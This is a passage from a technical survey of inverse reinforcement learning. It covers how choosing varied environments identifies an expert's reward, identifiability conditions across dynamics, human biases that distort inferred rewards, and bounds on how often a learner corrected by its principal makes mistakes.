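Each experiment has its own feasible reward set, and the true reward must lie in the overlap of these sets. Amin and Singh's learner tries to minimize the volume of this overlap, which can be weighted by a prior if some rewards seem more likely than others. Before each experiment, the learner calculates, for each available environment, how much volume the expert's least informative possible answer would remove. It then picks the environment where that amount is largest.

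This method is greedy, since the learner plans only one experiment ahead. It still does well because the volume removed is submodular, meaning that an experiment never removes more volume later than it would have earlier. This holds because the learner can't rule out the same reward twice.

Let OPT be the most volume that any strategy could guarantee to remove in n experiments. Submodularity implies that some environment is certain to close at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT. If there were no such environment, n experiments could never be sure of closing the whole gap, which contradicts the definition of OPT. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/n each time, and the greedy learner gets within ε of OPT after

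$$n\ln\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{\epsilon}$$

experiments. Here ε is a volume, not an error in the reward. To remove 99 per cent of what the best strategy could guarantee in five experiments, the greedy learner needs at most 24.

However, a small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. With two unknown rewards, a feasible region 1 long and 0.001 wide has almost no area, but one of the rewards could still be anything from 0 to 1. The learner may also waste experiments on states that would never affect a good policy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) avoids this by choosing the environment where the best policy under the learner's current beliefs has the highest expected regret. If no available environment has any expected regret, the learner's mean estimate of the reward leads to optimal behaviour in all of them, even if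 the reward remains uncertain.

### The maze experiment

Amin and Singh tested the greedy method in the same 10-by-10 mazes where Ng and Russell's rule had failed, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. The learner could place walls but couldn't make the expert jump between distant squares. It had to find the six rewarding squares and work out their relative values. Amin and Singh measured the error on the square the learner misjudged most, averaged over 20 simulations.

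They compared the greedy learner with two learners that chose mazes at random. One placed each wall with probability ½. The other varied the density of walls across rows and columns, which produced more diverse mazes. The greedy learner drew ten mazes from the second distribution and picked the one it expected to be most informative, using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. After each round, all three learners used a version of Ng and Russell's rule to choose a reward from the feasible set.

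| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze and penalty | 1 | more than 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze figure is the best result from 100 mazes, each tried with a range of penalties on large rewards.

An error of 0.97 is still large for this task, since it could make a square worth 1 look almost worthless. An error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish that square from a worthless one. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes could provide little more information. The greedy learner picked its mazes from the same distribution as one of the methods it was compared with, so its advantage over that method came from how it chose mazes, not from access to better ones.

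These experts were simulated and perfect, and the learner saw their whole policy each time. Villin and colleagues found in 2026 that choosing the environment also reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the expert is noisy and the learner sees only trajectories.

### When the expert doesn't maximise expected reward

The binary search cannot recover from a mistake. If the expert on B accidentally stays when p = ½, the learner concludes that B is worth at least ½. Six correct answers then bring its estimate down to about ½, but never to ⅓. Learners facing noisy experts need to be able to revise earlier conclusions.

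A consistent bias is harder to notice than an occasional slip. Health economists have long used a version of the second stage, called the standard gamble, to measure how bad illnesses are. They ask people to imagine choosing between living with an illness and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. If people maximise expected value, the p at which they are indifferent is the value of life with the illness, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

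Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, gave this task to students in Rotterdam, using four successive choices to narrow down p. They also found that the median student gave losses twice as much weight as gains, and that most students overweighted small probabilities. Correcting for both effects lowered the average values of three states of ill health from 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52 to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.32.

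Loss aversion alone can produce a large error. Someone who compares the treatment with their present state, which has value U, sees a possible gain of 1 − U and a possible loss of U. If losses count double, they are indifferent when p(1 − U) = 2(1 − p)U. For U = 0.6, the learner's binary search would therefore settle on p = 0.75, and more questions would not correct the error. The learner would then wrongly predict that the person prefers this state to spending 70 per cent of their time in the best state and the rest in the worst.

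The corrected figures are also uncertain, because they rely on the assumption that people use the state of ill health as their point of comparison, and Lipman and colleagues say the method needs further validation. But the corrections were between 0.2 and 0.25, at least 20 times the maximum error of 0.01 that seven halvings are supposed to guarantee.

The first stage is safer because its outcomes are certain. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model an expert's attitude to risk as a separate function that converts total reward into its value to the expert. They prove that this function does not affect optimal behaviour when every outcome is certain. Amin and Singh's learner would therefore still identify the right best and worst states from a risk-averse expert, and would be misled only when it uses gambles.

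Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. For ten of them, the choice in a given state depended on how much they had already earned. A policy that depends only on the current state can't describe these ten people, so they don't fit Amin and Singh's model of an expert. The sample was small, but the effect appeared even in a very simple problem.

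Observing the expert in several environments can help here too. If the learner knows the reward, seeing all the optimal policies for every possible dynamics and reward would identify the expert's risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning the reward and the risk attitude together for later work. One approach might be to first estimate the reward in environments without chance, then offer gambles to measure the risk attitude.

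### When the reward changes

Combining experiments makes sense only if the expert has the same reward in all of them. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who puts a mouse in different mazes to find out what motivates it. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analysed data from ten thirsty mice that explored a single dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. A model that switched between three rewards, which the researchers interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring, predicted the mice's movements better than models with one fixed reward.

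The mice may still have had stable preferences. They could collect water only once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave. A single reward might explain more of this behaviour if the state included thirst and the time since the last drink. But the learner would have to know that these variables mattered, and control them as carefully as it controls the walls.

How people learned about their options can also affect what they choose. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, had 561 people in 11 countries learn by trial and error which icons paid the most points. Some pairs of icons paid 10 points or nothing, and others paid 1 point or nothing. People then chose between the better icon from a low-paying pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse icon from a high-paying pair, worth 2.5. They picked the more valuable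 icon only 33 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead stated the prizes and probabilities, people chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

The participants presumably wanted points throughout, but they carried over from the first task a sense of each icon's value relative to its old partner. A learner that moved options between environments and assumed that choices reflected the icons' true values would rank these two in the wrong order. The difference between the two versions of the task suggests that the learner could reduce this error by describing each new environment to the expert.

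A learner may not notice that the reward has changed. If the feasible sets from all the experiments overlap only in constant rewards, the learner can tell that something is wrong. But in Amin and Singh's binary search, the learner never repeats a question, so it can reach a precise estimate from answers that reflect different preferences.

### What the learner and expert must know

The expert has to know the dynamics that the learner sets. Suppose the learner offers a gamble with p = 0.5 and the expert on B thinks the chance of reaching D is only 0.3. The expert stays, and the learner wrongly concludes that B is worth more than ½. The learner makes the same kind of mistake in a maze if it closes a gap with a wall and the expert, not knowing this, still heads for the gap.

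Mazes also require the learner to know the discount factor, because the learner compares rewards by how far the expert will walk for them. If the expert passes up x for a square y that is seven steps closer, y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x if the discount factor is 0.8, but nearly half as much if it is 0.9. The gambles avoid this problem because their outcomes are permanent.

### Which environments can anyone build?

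Permanent outcomes are hard to arrange for a real person. To run the second stage as written, an experimenter would have to be willing to leave someone in their worst state forever. The standard gamble avoids this by asking people to imagine the outcomes, but the learner then relies on what people think they would do.

Smaller changes are often practical. A robotics laboratory can move objects or change their weight, and a driving simulator can change the road. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't need the whole set of environments at the start, since users can build a few new ones before each round. If the dynamics can't change, the learner may still be able to vary the task. Amin and Singh studied this case with Nan Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

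A limited set of environments can leave errors that more demonstrations won't fix. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the learner could lose in a new environment, under their model of a noisy expert. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other depends on aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment and in none of the available ones. Only adding a different kind of environment to the set can reduce that second part.

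## How few environments are enough when the expert is noisy?

A perfect expert only reveals which option is better, so Amin and Singh's learner needs a new environment each time it halves its uncertainty. An expert that makes mistakes also reveals how much better that option is, by how often it picks the worse one. With such an expert, two environments can be enough to identify the reward if they differ in the right way.

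The results use the maximum causal entropy expert, which many papers call entropy-regularised. At each step it collects its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its choice. Let V(s) be the highest total it can expect from state s, bonus included, and Q(s, a) the total if it starts with action a. Its policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

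The reward r(s, a) depends on the state and on the action the expert takes there.

### Why one environment isn't enough

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Substituting that into the policy and taking logarithms gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

A learner with enough demonstrations knows π, and it is assumed to know β, γ and the dynamics P, but it doesn't know V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the policy doesn't constrain V. If V is replaced with any set of numbers, one for each state, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its values.

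Counting gives the same answer. The three-square corridor has three actions on each square, so there are nine unknown rewards. The policy gives two independent numbers per square, because the three action probabilities add up to one. Those six numbers leave three degrees of freedom, one for each square. This freedom is potential shaping again, with the difference between two candidate value functions as the potential.

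A learner confined to one environment can still choose, by convention, one reward to estimate from the family of rewards that fit the expert's behavior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects this reward by least squares and bounds the error of estimating it from a finite sample. The expert's actual reward may be a different member of the family.

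### What the second environment adds

Now suppose the learner also sees the expert pursue the same reward under different dynamics. The formula must give the same r(s, a) both times, so

$$V_1(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)V_1(s') - V_2(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)V_2(s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

The learner can estimate everything on the right-hand side. The left-hand side has two unknowns per state, and each state-action pair gives one linear equation. Adding the same constant to V₁ and V₂ doesn't change the left-hand side, so the equations can't determine that constant. It corresponds to adding a fixed amount to every reward, which is harmless here.

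Cao and colleagues proved that if this constant is the only freedom left, the reward is identified up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run, and showed that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P^{1}_{a_1} & I-\gamma P^{2}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P^{1}_{a_k} & I-\gamma P^{2}_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

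The rank counts the independent equations. There are 2|S| unknowns and one is always free, so 2|S| − 1 is the highest rank possible.

### Two walls in the corridor

Suppose the expert's reward in the corridor depends on the square it is standing on when it acts, and perhaps also on the action. A wall separates y from x in the first environment and w from y in the second.

The remaining freedom comes from functions v₁ and v₂ that make the left-hand side of the equation zero everywhere. Staying put has the same effect in both environments, so v₁ and v₂ must be the same function, v. For any other action from a given square, v must then have the same value at the squares it leads to in the two environments. Stepping right from y hits the wall in the first environment and reaches x in the second, so v(y) = v(x). Stepping left from y reaches w in the first and hits the wall in the second, so v(w)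 = v(y). Therefore v is constant, the rank is 5, as required, and the learner recovers all nine rewards up to a shared constant.

The condition fails if the second environment is the open corridor. The two environments then differ only in moves between y and x, so they don't constrain v(w) relative to the other two values, and the rank is 4. With γ = 0.5, the learner can't tell the true reward from one that adds 1 for stepping right on w, adds ½ for any other action on w, and subtracts ½ for stepping left from y. If a wall later goes up between w and y, pushing against it becomes the best action on w under the second reward.

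Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be identified from two experts with different discount factors, even if they act in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues' condition for this is the same as the condition for identifying, from one noisy expert, a reward that depends only on the state. The open corridor meets this condition because the three actions on y lead to all three squares. A board where every move switches between black and white squares fails it. On that board, a bonus of c on black squares and a penalty of c/γ on white ones cancel along every path.

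### What no environment can reveal

The rank condition is often easy to meet. In Rolland and colleagues' tests, it held for all 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states, and for two 10-by-10 grids that differed only in how often moves did not go as intended.

Observing experts in several environments always fails to identify the reward when part of the state changes by itself. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. An expert who loves sunshine and one who hates it will act identically, because neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward in such a problem, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. Stock prices and customer demand can raise the same difficulty.

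This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when rewards learned in two environments will work in a third. They find that every reward compatible with the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third exactly when observing an expert there would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid with wind from four directions, the reward was never identifiable, but observing four experts, each facing a different mixture of winds, was enough to predict behaviour under any other mixture.

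Prior knowledge about the reward helps too. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with productivity outside its control, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment made the weights exactly identifiable.

### Two environments that are barely different enough

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the learner knows both policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the answer is yes but the learner may still get the reward backwards.

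There are two states, and the expert receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In the first environment, it moves to state 0 with probability 75 per cent whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 25 per cent, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount b. The rank is the required 3 for any b above zero, but if b is zero, the actions never matter, the expert chooses at random, and the rank is 2.

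When b = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the expert slightly avoids the action that keeps it in state 0, picking it about 49.8 per cent of the time. An expert with the opposite reward, which loses 1 in state 1, would pick it 50.2 per cent of the time. The learner would need roughly 200,000 observed choices in that state to tell the two experts apart with 98 per cent reliability. With fewer, it could easily settle on the opposite reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that, in a new environment where actions have large effects, this mistake reduces the total discounted reward by about 4.8, where earning 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

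Each environment confines the inferred reward to a strip around the true reward. The strip is narrow in the directions that the expert's behaviour reveals and unbounded in the others. Two strips overlap in a diamond, which is small when they cross at a right angle and very long when they are nearly parallel. If each strip extends 0.01 to either side of the true reward, the furthest corner of the diamond is 0.014 from the true reward when the strips cross at 90 degrees and 0.57 from it when they cross at 2 degrees.

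In higher dimensions, the corresponding quantities are called principal angles. The first is always zero, because neither environment reveals the constant. The second, θ, determines how well the reward transfers. If the expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward in both environments, then the loss in any environment is at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

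where C depends on the problem but not on the angle. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

Environments with nearly the same dynamics always have small angles between them, so a second environment that is almost a copy of the first adds little. But environments with very different dynamics can also have small angles between them. In the two-state example, the dynamics look very different, at 75 and 25 per cent, but they hide almost the same things about the reward. A learner choosing a second environment should therefore compare what the environments hide rather than how different they look.

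Small angles are useful when the learner only wants to reuse a reward in a similar environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments whose largest angle to the original is small.

The constant C can be enormous. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1/β, two of the factors in its formula already multiply to about two trillion. The bound is a worst case, so it is mainly useful for showing whether a larger angle helps or hurts transfer. In their grid-world simulations, with one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and improved transfer to a south wind.

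### Choosing environments by expected regret

None of these results tells the learner which environments to pick. One answer is the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who pick the environment with the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

Here T is an environment, R is a reward drawn from the learner's beliefs, and the bracket is the reward lost by following π instead of the best policy for R. An environment scores near zero if no policy does well there under any reward, or if the same behaviour is best under all plausible rewards.

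The first test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. Random mazes also left goals undiscovered, and some were unsolvable.

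For larger problems, where keeping a full set of beliefs takes too much computation, the learner makes a separate reward estimate from each environment and looks for the environment where its combined estimate does worst when judged by the separate ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this on a continuous maze and three simulated bodies with altered gravity or proportions. Each method saw 50 demonstrations. The scores below are for environments where the learner had never seen the expert, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

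| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments helped in nearly every case. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and for the swimmer, but made no clear difference for the other two. For the swimmer, copying the expert beat every method that learned a reward, because the same movements kept working when the body and gravity changed. The number of policies the method has to compute grows with the square of the number of rounds, and there is no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

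### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues later gave such a guarantee. In each of n rounds, their learner picks an environment from a finite list, sees m demonstrations there, and updates its estimate. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ.

For a round in environment P, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = V^{*}_{P}(\theta) - \theta\cdot\hat\phi.$$

V*(θ) is the highest total reward a policy could get in P if the weights were θ, including the bonus for unpredictability, and φ̂ is the average total of each feature in the expert's demonstrations. The loss is lowest when the best policy for θ has the same average feature totals as the expert. The learner minimises the sum of the losses from all rounds. It first removes from each loss the directions of θ that can't be inferred from that environment, so that chance variation in the demonstrations doesn't shift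 the estimate along them.

Suppose, for example, that the expert chooses between an option worth θ and one worth 0, with β = 2, and takes the first in 15 of 20 demonstrations. The loss, ½ log(1 + e^{2θ}) − 0.75θ, is smallest at θ ≈ 0.55, where the model predicts that the expert takes the first option 75 per cent of the time.

The more sharply the loss curves, the more precisely the learner can locate its minimum. In this example, the curvature is βp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert takes the option, so demonstrations reveal the most when the decision is close. When θ = 0, the expert takes the option half the time and the curvature is 0.5. When θ = 2, the expert takes it 98 per cent of the time and the curvature is only 0.035, so the learner would need about 14 times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

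When θ has many weights, the curvature is a matrix with a value for every direction of θ. The learner adds up the matrices from the environments it has used to get its accumulated information in each direction.

### Warm up, then choose

For each environment on the list, Villin and colleagues calculate an information gain. This is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information one more visit would provide to the information the learner already has. They prove that the regret in an environment is at most its information gain times a factor shared by all environments. The learner should therefore go next to the environment with the largest information gain, because its regret guarantee is the weakest.

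Computing the gain requires the curvature at the true weights, which are unknown. The algorithm therefore warms up by visiting the environments in turn. Once its estimate of the weights is close enough that the estimated curvature is within a constant factor of the true curvature, it switches to picking the environment with the highest estimated gain.

After n rounds, with a warm-up of at most half of them and not too many demonstrations per round, the worst regret over the whole list is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

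$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}.$$

d_U is the number of independent directions of θ that the environments reveal between them. d⋆ is a similar measure that also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are.

The proof works because the logarithm of total information grows slowly. Every visit with a high gain multiplies the information in some direction, but n visits can raise this logarithm by only about d_U log n, so the average gain per visit is at most of order d_U log n / n. Gains never rise as information accumulates, so by the end every environment's gain must be about that low.

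Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. In many results in the field, including the one for AceIRL, halving the bound takes four times the data. The rate is better here because a noisy expert's policy changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error in θ causes a loss proportional to its square.

The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate. If only one of 1,000 environments is informative, a learner that visits them in turn wastes 999 of every 1,000 visits, and its bound grows with the length of the list. Active selection replaces the list's length in that bound with d_U, which helps only if the list is longer than d_U.

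For environments outside the list, the bound also includes error from directions of θ that no environment on the list reveals, which more demonstrations can't fix. In the corridor, this error arises if the learner's list contains only the open version and the one with a wall between y and x, and the wall then moves to the other side of y.

### Twenty demonstrations instead of a hundred

Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and controlled each set's diversity through the angles between its environments. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, the choice of environment made no difference. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

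| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly diverse sets, nearly all the improvement came from variety, and taking the environments in turn was almost as good as actively selecting them. In the uneven sets, taking them in turn was barely better than copying the expert in a single environment, while active selection cut the regret by more than a third.

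The largest saving in demonstrations came with a list of 100 mazes, where active selection without a warm-up needed 20 to reach the regret that taking turns reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal, which Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded as useless. They help because an entropy-regularised expert that can't reach a goal wanders evenly among the squares it can reach, so the learner can infer that none of those squares is worth more than the others. A person might just give up, so this advantage may not carry over to human experts.

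The experiments are good evidence for the selection rule, but they don't test the theorem. The version that did best skipped the warm-up that the theorem requires, so it has no guarantee. Spending a third of the demonstrations on a warm-up raised the regret by about 15 per cent in the unevenly diverse sets. The theorem's warm-up would be far longer, because the information it requires grows with the fourth power of demonstration length. With the experiments' settings (100 steps and β = 20), the formula requires more than ten million rounds. The bound's d_U also probably exceeds ten in the random environments, which have 100 separate weights, so the theory doesn't predict an advantage over taking turns there.

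### When the model of the expert is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the features, the dynamics and β, that the reward is linear in the features, and that the expert is exactly entropy-regularised. The simulations met all these conditions.

In an appendix, Villin and colleagues relax the last condition by letting the expert act as if its weights were slightly different from the true ones, with the same difference in every environment. The regret bound then grows by an amount proportional to the expert's own regret under the true weights. The learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs, and more demonstrations don't improve the transfer.

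A wrong β is a special case. If the learner assumes β = 2.5 and the expert has β = 2, the expert looks just like one with β = 2.5 whose rewards are all 20 per cent smaller. The extra regret grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20 per cent error can cause up to four times as much extra regret as a 10 per cent error.

This theorem covers only small errors, and the largest error it allows shrinks as demonstrations get longer. With the settings used in the experiments and a reward vector of length 1 that the environments fully reveal, β would have to be right to within about 0.0005 per cent. The theorem also requires a single set of weights to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. A person who weighs losses more heavily than gains may act as if they had one reward in a safe environment and another in a risky one, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

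## How often does a learner err if it is corrected only after mistakes?

So far, the expert has given as many demonstrations as the learner wanted. Most people would rather let an assistant work and step in only when it makes a serious mistake. The assistant also usually can't choose its tasks. A useful guarantee for such a learner limits how often anyone has to correct it.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that is corrected only after mistakes. The expert, who is also the principal, has a lasting reward θ⋆ that applies in every task. Each task adds its own reward R, and the expert acts to maximise θ⋆ + R. For a self-driving car, θ⋆ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, while R rewards completing a parallel park. The learner knows R and the dynamics, and proposes a policy. If the policy's value is more than ε below that of the best policy, the expert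 demonstrates what it would have done. A policy's value is its discounted average reward per step. By convention, the lasting reward is 0 in one reference state, and it lies between −1 and 1 in the other states.

### Task rewards set the scale

Suppose first that the learner chooses the tasks. It can use a single environment, in which the expert either stays in its current state forever or moves to the reference state and remains there. If the task imposes a penalty of 0.5 per step in state y, the expert stays only if y is worth at least 0.5 to it. The learner can find the value of y to within 0.01 in seven tasks by binary search on the penalty. As in Amin and Singh's earlier method, one demonstration can test every state at once, each with its own penalty, so the learner needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find every state's value to within ε, however many states there are.

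Task rewards come in known units, so they can show how far apart the expert's worst and best states are, which the gambles in that earlier method couldn't. If every lasting reward doubled, the expert would accept twice the charge before leaving y. An expert with no lasting preferences would leave to avoid even the smallest charge, so the learner can now rule out the all-zero reward.

Two lasting rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every task only if they differ by a constant. To tell θ from θ′, the learner can set R = −θ′. An expert with θ′ then doesn't care what happens, but an expert with θ still has preferences in some environment, unless θ − θ′ is the same in every state.

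This relies on the expert giving the task reward full weight. A worker who gives it half weight would stay on y until the charge reached twice what y is worth to them, so the learner would estimate every lasting reward at twice its true value. More tasks wouldn't reveal the error, because maximising θ⋆ + ½R and maximising 2θ⋆ + R lead to the same choices.

### One cut per mistake

The tasks may now arrive in any order, even one chosen to make the learner err. The vector x lists the share of time a policy spends in each state other than the reference state, and d is its length. If the task reward R is also 0 in the reference state, the policy's value is (θ⋆ + R)·x. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead.

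The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is certain to contain θ⋆. It acts as if the centre c were the lasting reward. When the expert corrects it, the learner can compare its own list x with the expert's list x⋆:

$$(\theta_\star + R)\cdot(x_\star - x) > \varepsilon, \qquad (c + R)\cdot(x_\star - x) \le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the expert corrects only losses above ε, and the second because the learner's policy was the best one for c. Subtracting them removes R:

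$$(\theta_\star - c)\cdot(x_\star - x) > \varepsilon.$$

So θ⋆ lies on a known side of a flat cut through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

In the corridor, take w as the reference state and suppose the expert values y at 0 and x at 0.8. A task starts on y and gives an extra reward of 0.3 for each step spent there. The learner's first estimate is 0 for both squares, so it stays on y and receives 0.3 per step, while the expert would go to x and receive 0.8. After the correction, the learner keeps only rewards under which x is worth at least as much as y. The centre of the remaining set is −⅓ for y and ⅓ for x, so the learner goes to x if the same task comes up again.

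The correction shows more than this. To outweigh the task reward and exceed ε = 0.1, x must be worth at least 0.4 more than y. The algorithm does not use this extra information, because a cut through the centre is enough for the proof.

### Why the mistakes run out

Each cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a standard result from linear programming. With d = 3, the cut after each mistake removes at least about 12 per cent of the volume.

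The volume can't shrink forever, because the learner never discards rewards very close to θ⋆. If it discards some θ, then (θ − c)·(x⋆ − x) < 0, and combining this with the earlier inequality gives (θ⋆ − θ)·(x⋆ − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x⋆ − x sum to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ⋆ by more than ε/2 in some state. The learner therefore keeps every possible reward that is within ε/2 of θ⋆ in all states. These rewards form a box that contains a ball of radius ε/4, even if θ⋆ is at a corner of the range of possible rewards.

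The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the minimum reduction per mistake gives the bound:

$$M \le 2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 24 × log 69.3 ≈ 101.7, so the learner makes at most 101 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the bound to 156, and doubling d to 6 while keeping ε at 0.1 raises it to 385. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) extends the argument to rewards that depend on a known context.

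No learner can avoid mistakes entirely. An adversary can ask about one state at a time and set R so that the learner cannot tell whether the total reward there is positive or negative. The learner then errs about half the time, and each answer only halves its uncertainty about that state. This forces on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only 1.5 mistakes on average, which is far below the upper bound.

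Part of the gap comes from using ellipsoids. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem, in which a map service recommends a route and sees which one the user takes. Some of its algorithms cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining region. By a theorem of Grünbaum, such a cut leaves at most 63 per cent of the volume, whatever d is. Using this in the proof above lowers the limit from 101 to 24 for d = 3, and from about 121,000 to 804 for d = 100. The new limit matches the order of the lower bound, but finding the centre of gravity takes much more computation.

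### Correcting a single run

In practice, the expert sees the learner act once and demonstrates one trajectory. Since a good policy can do badly on a single run by chance, Amin, Jiang and Singh have the expert judge each action instead, and correct any that is worse than the best available action by more than ε. The expert then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state.

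A single demonstration is a noisy sample of what the expert would do, so the learner collects a batch of corrections and makes one cut from their average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. Halving ε now roughly quadruples the bound, where before it only added a fixed number.

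### Counting losses instead of mistakes

If ε = 0.1, a loss of 0.11 and a loss of 2 each count as one mistake, and losses below ε don't count. A learner that loses 0.09 in each of a million tasks therefore has a mistake count of zero.

Recent work on online inverse linear optimisation, where the expert reveals its choice after every task, bounds the total loss instead. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose total loss is of order d, however many tasks there are. Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical research built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result without human help after the initial prompt.

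A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound on total loss to 13√d. On the paper's scale, where no single loss exceeds 2, a learner with d = 3 loses less than 23 in total, however many tasks it faces. No learner can guarantee an average total below √d. The paper's model has no task rewards, but R cancels from the inequalities as before, so the bound still holds with them. If the expert corrects the learner only after losses above ε, the bound applies only to the total loss on the corrected tasks.

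A learner can keep making mistakes forever and still have a finite total loss, if the mistakes shrink fast enough. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, notes that a bound on total loss doesn't limit the number of suboptimal recommendations. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, does limit that number, but assumes that some reward makes the expert's choice the best by a fixed margin in every task.

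### Few mistakes, wrong reward

After its one correction in the corridor, the learner values y at −⅓ and x at ⅓, but the true values are 0 and 0.8. However often the same task came up, the learner would not err again, so these estimates would never improve.

Now suppose a wall blocks the way to x and a new task gives a reward of 0.2 per step on y. The learner values y at −0.13 in total and leaves for w, but the expert would stay and receive 0.2. The learner can learn something about y from this mistake that it could not have learned from the first task. People may also discover their own preferences this way. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't specify a brand until they saw the agent do something they didn't want.

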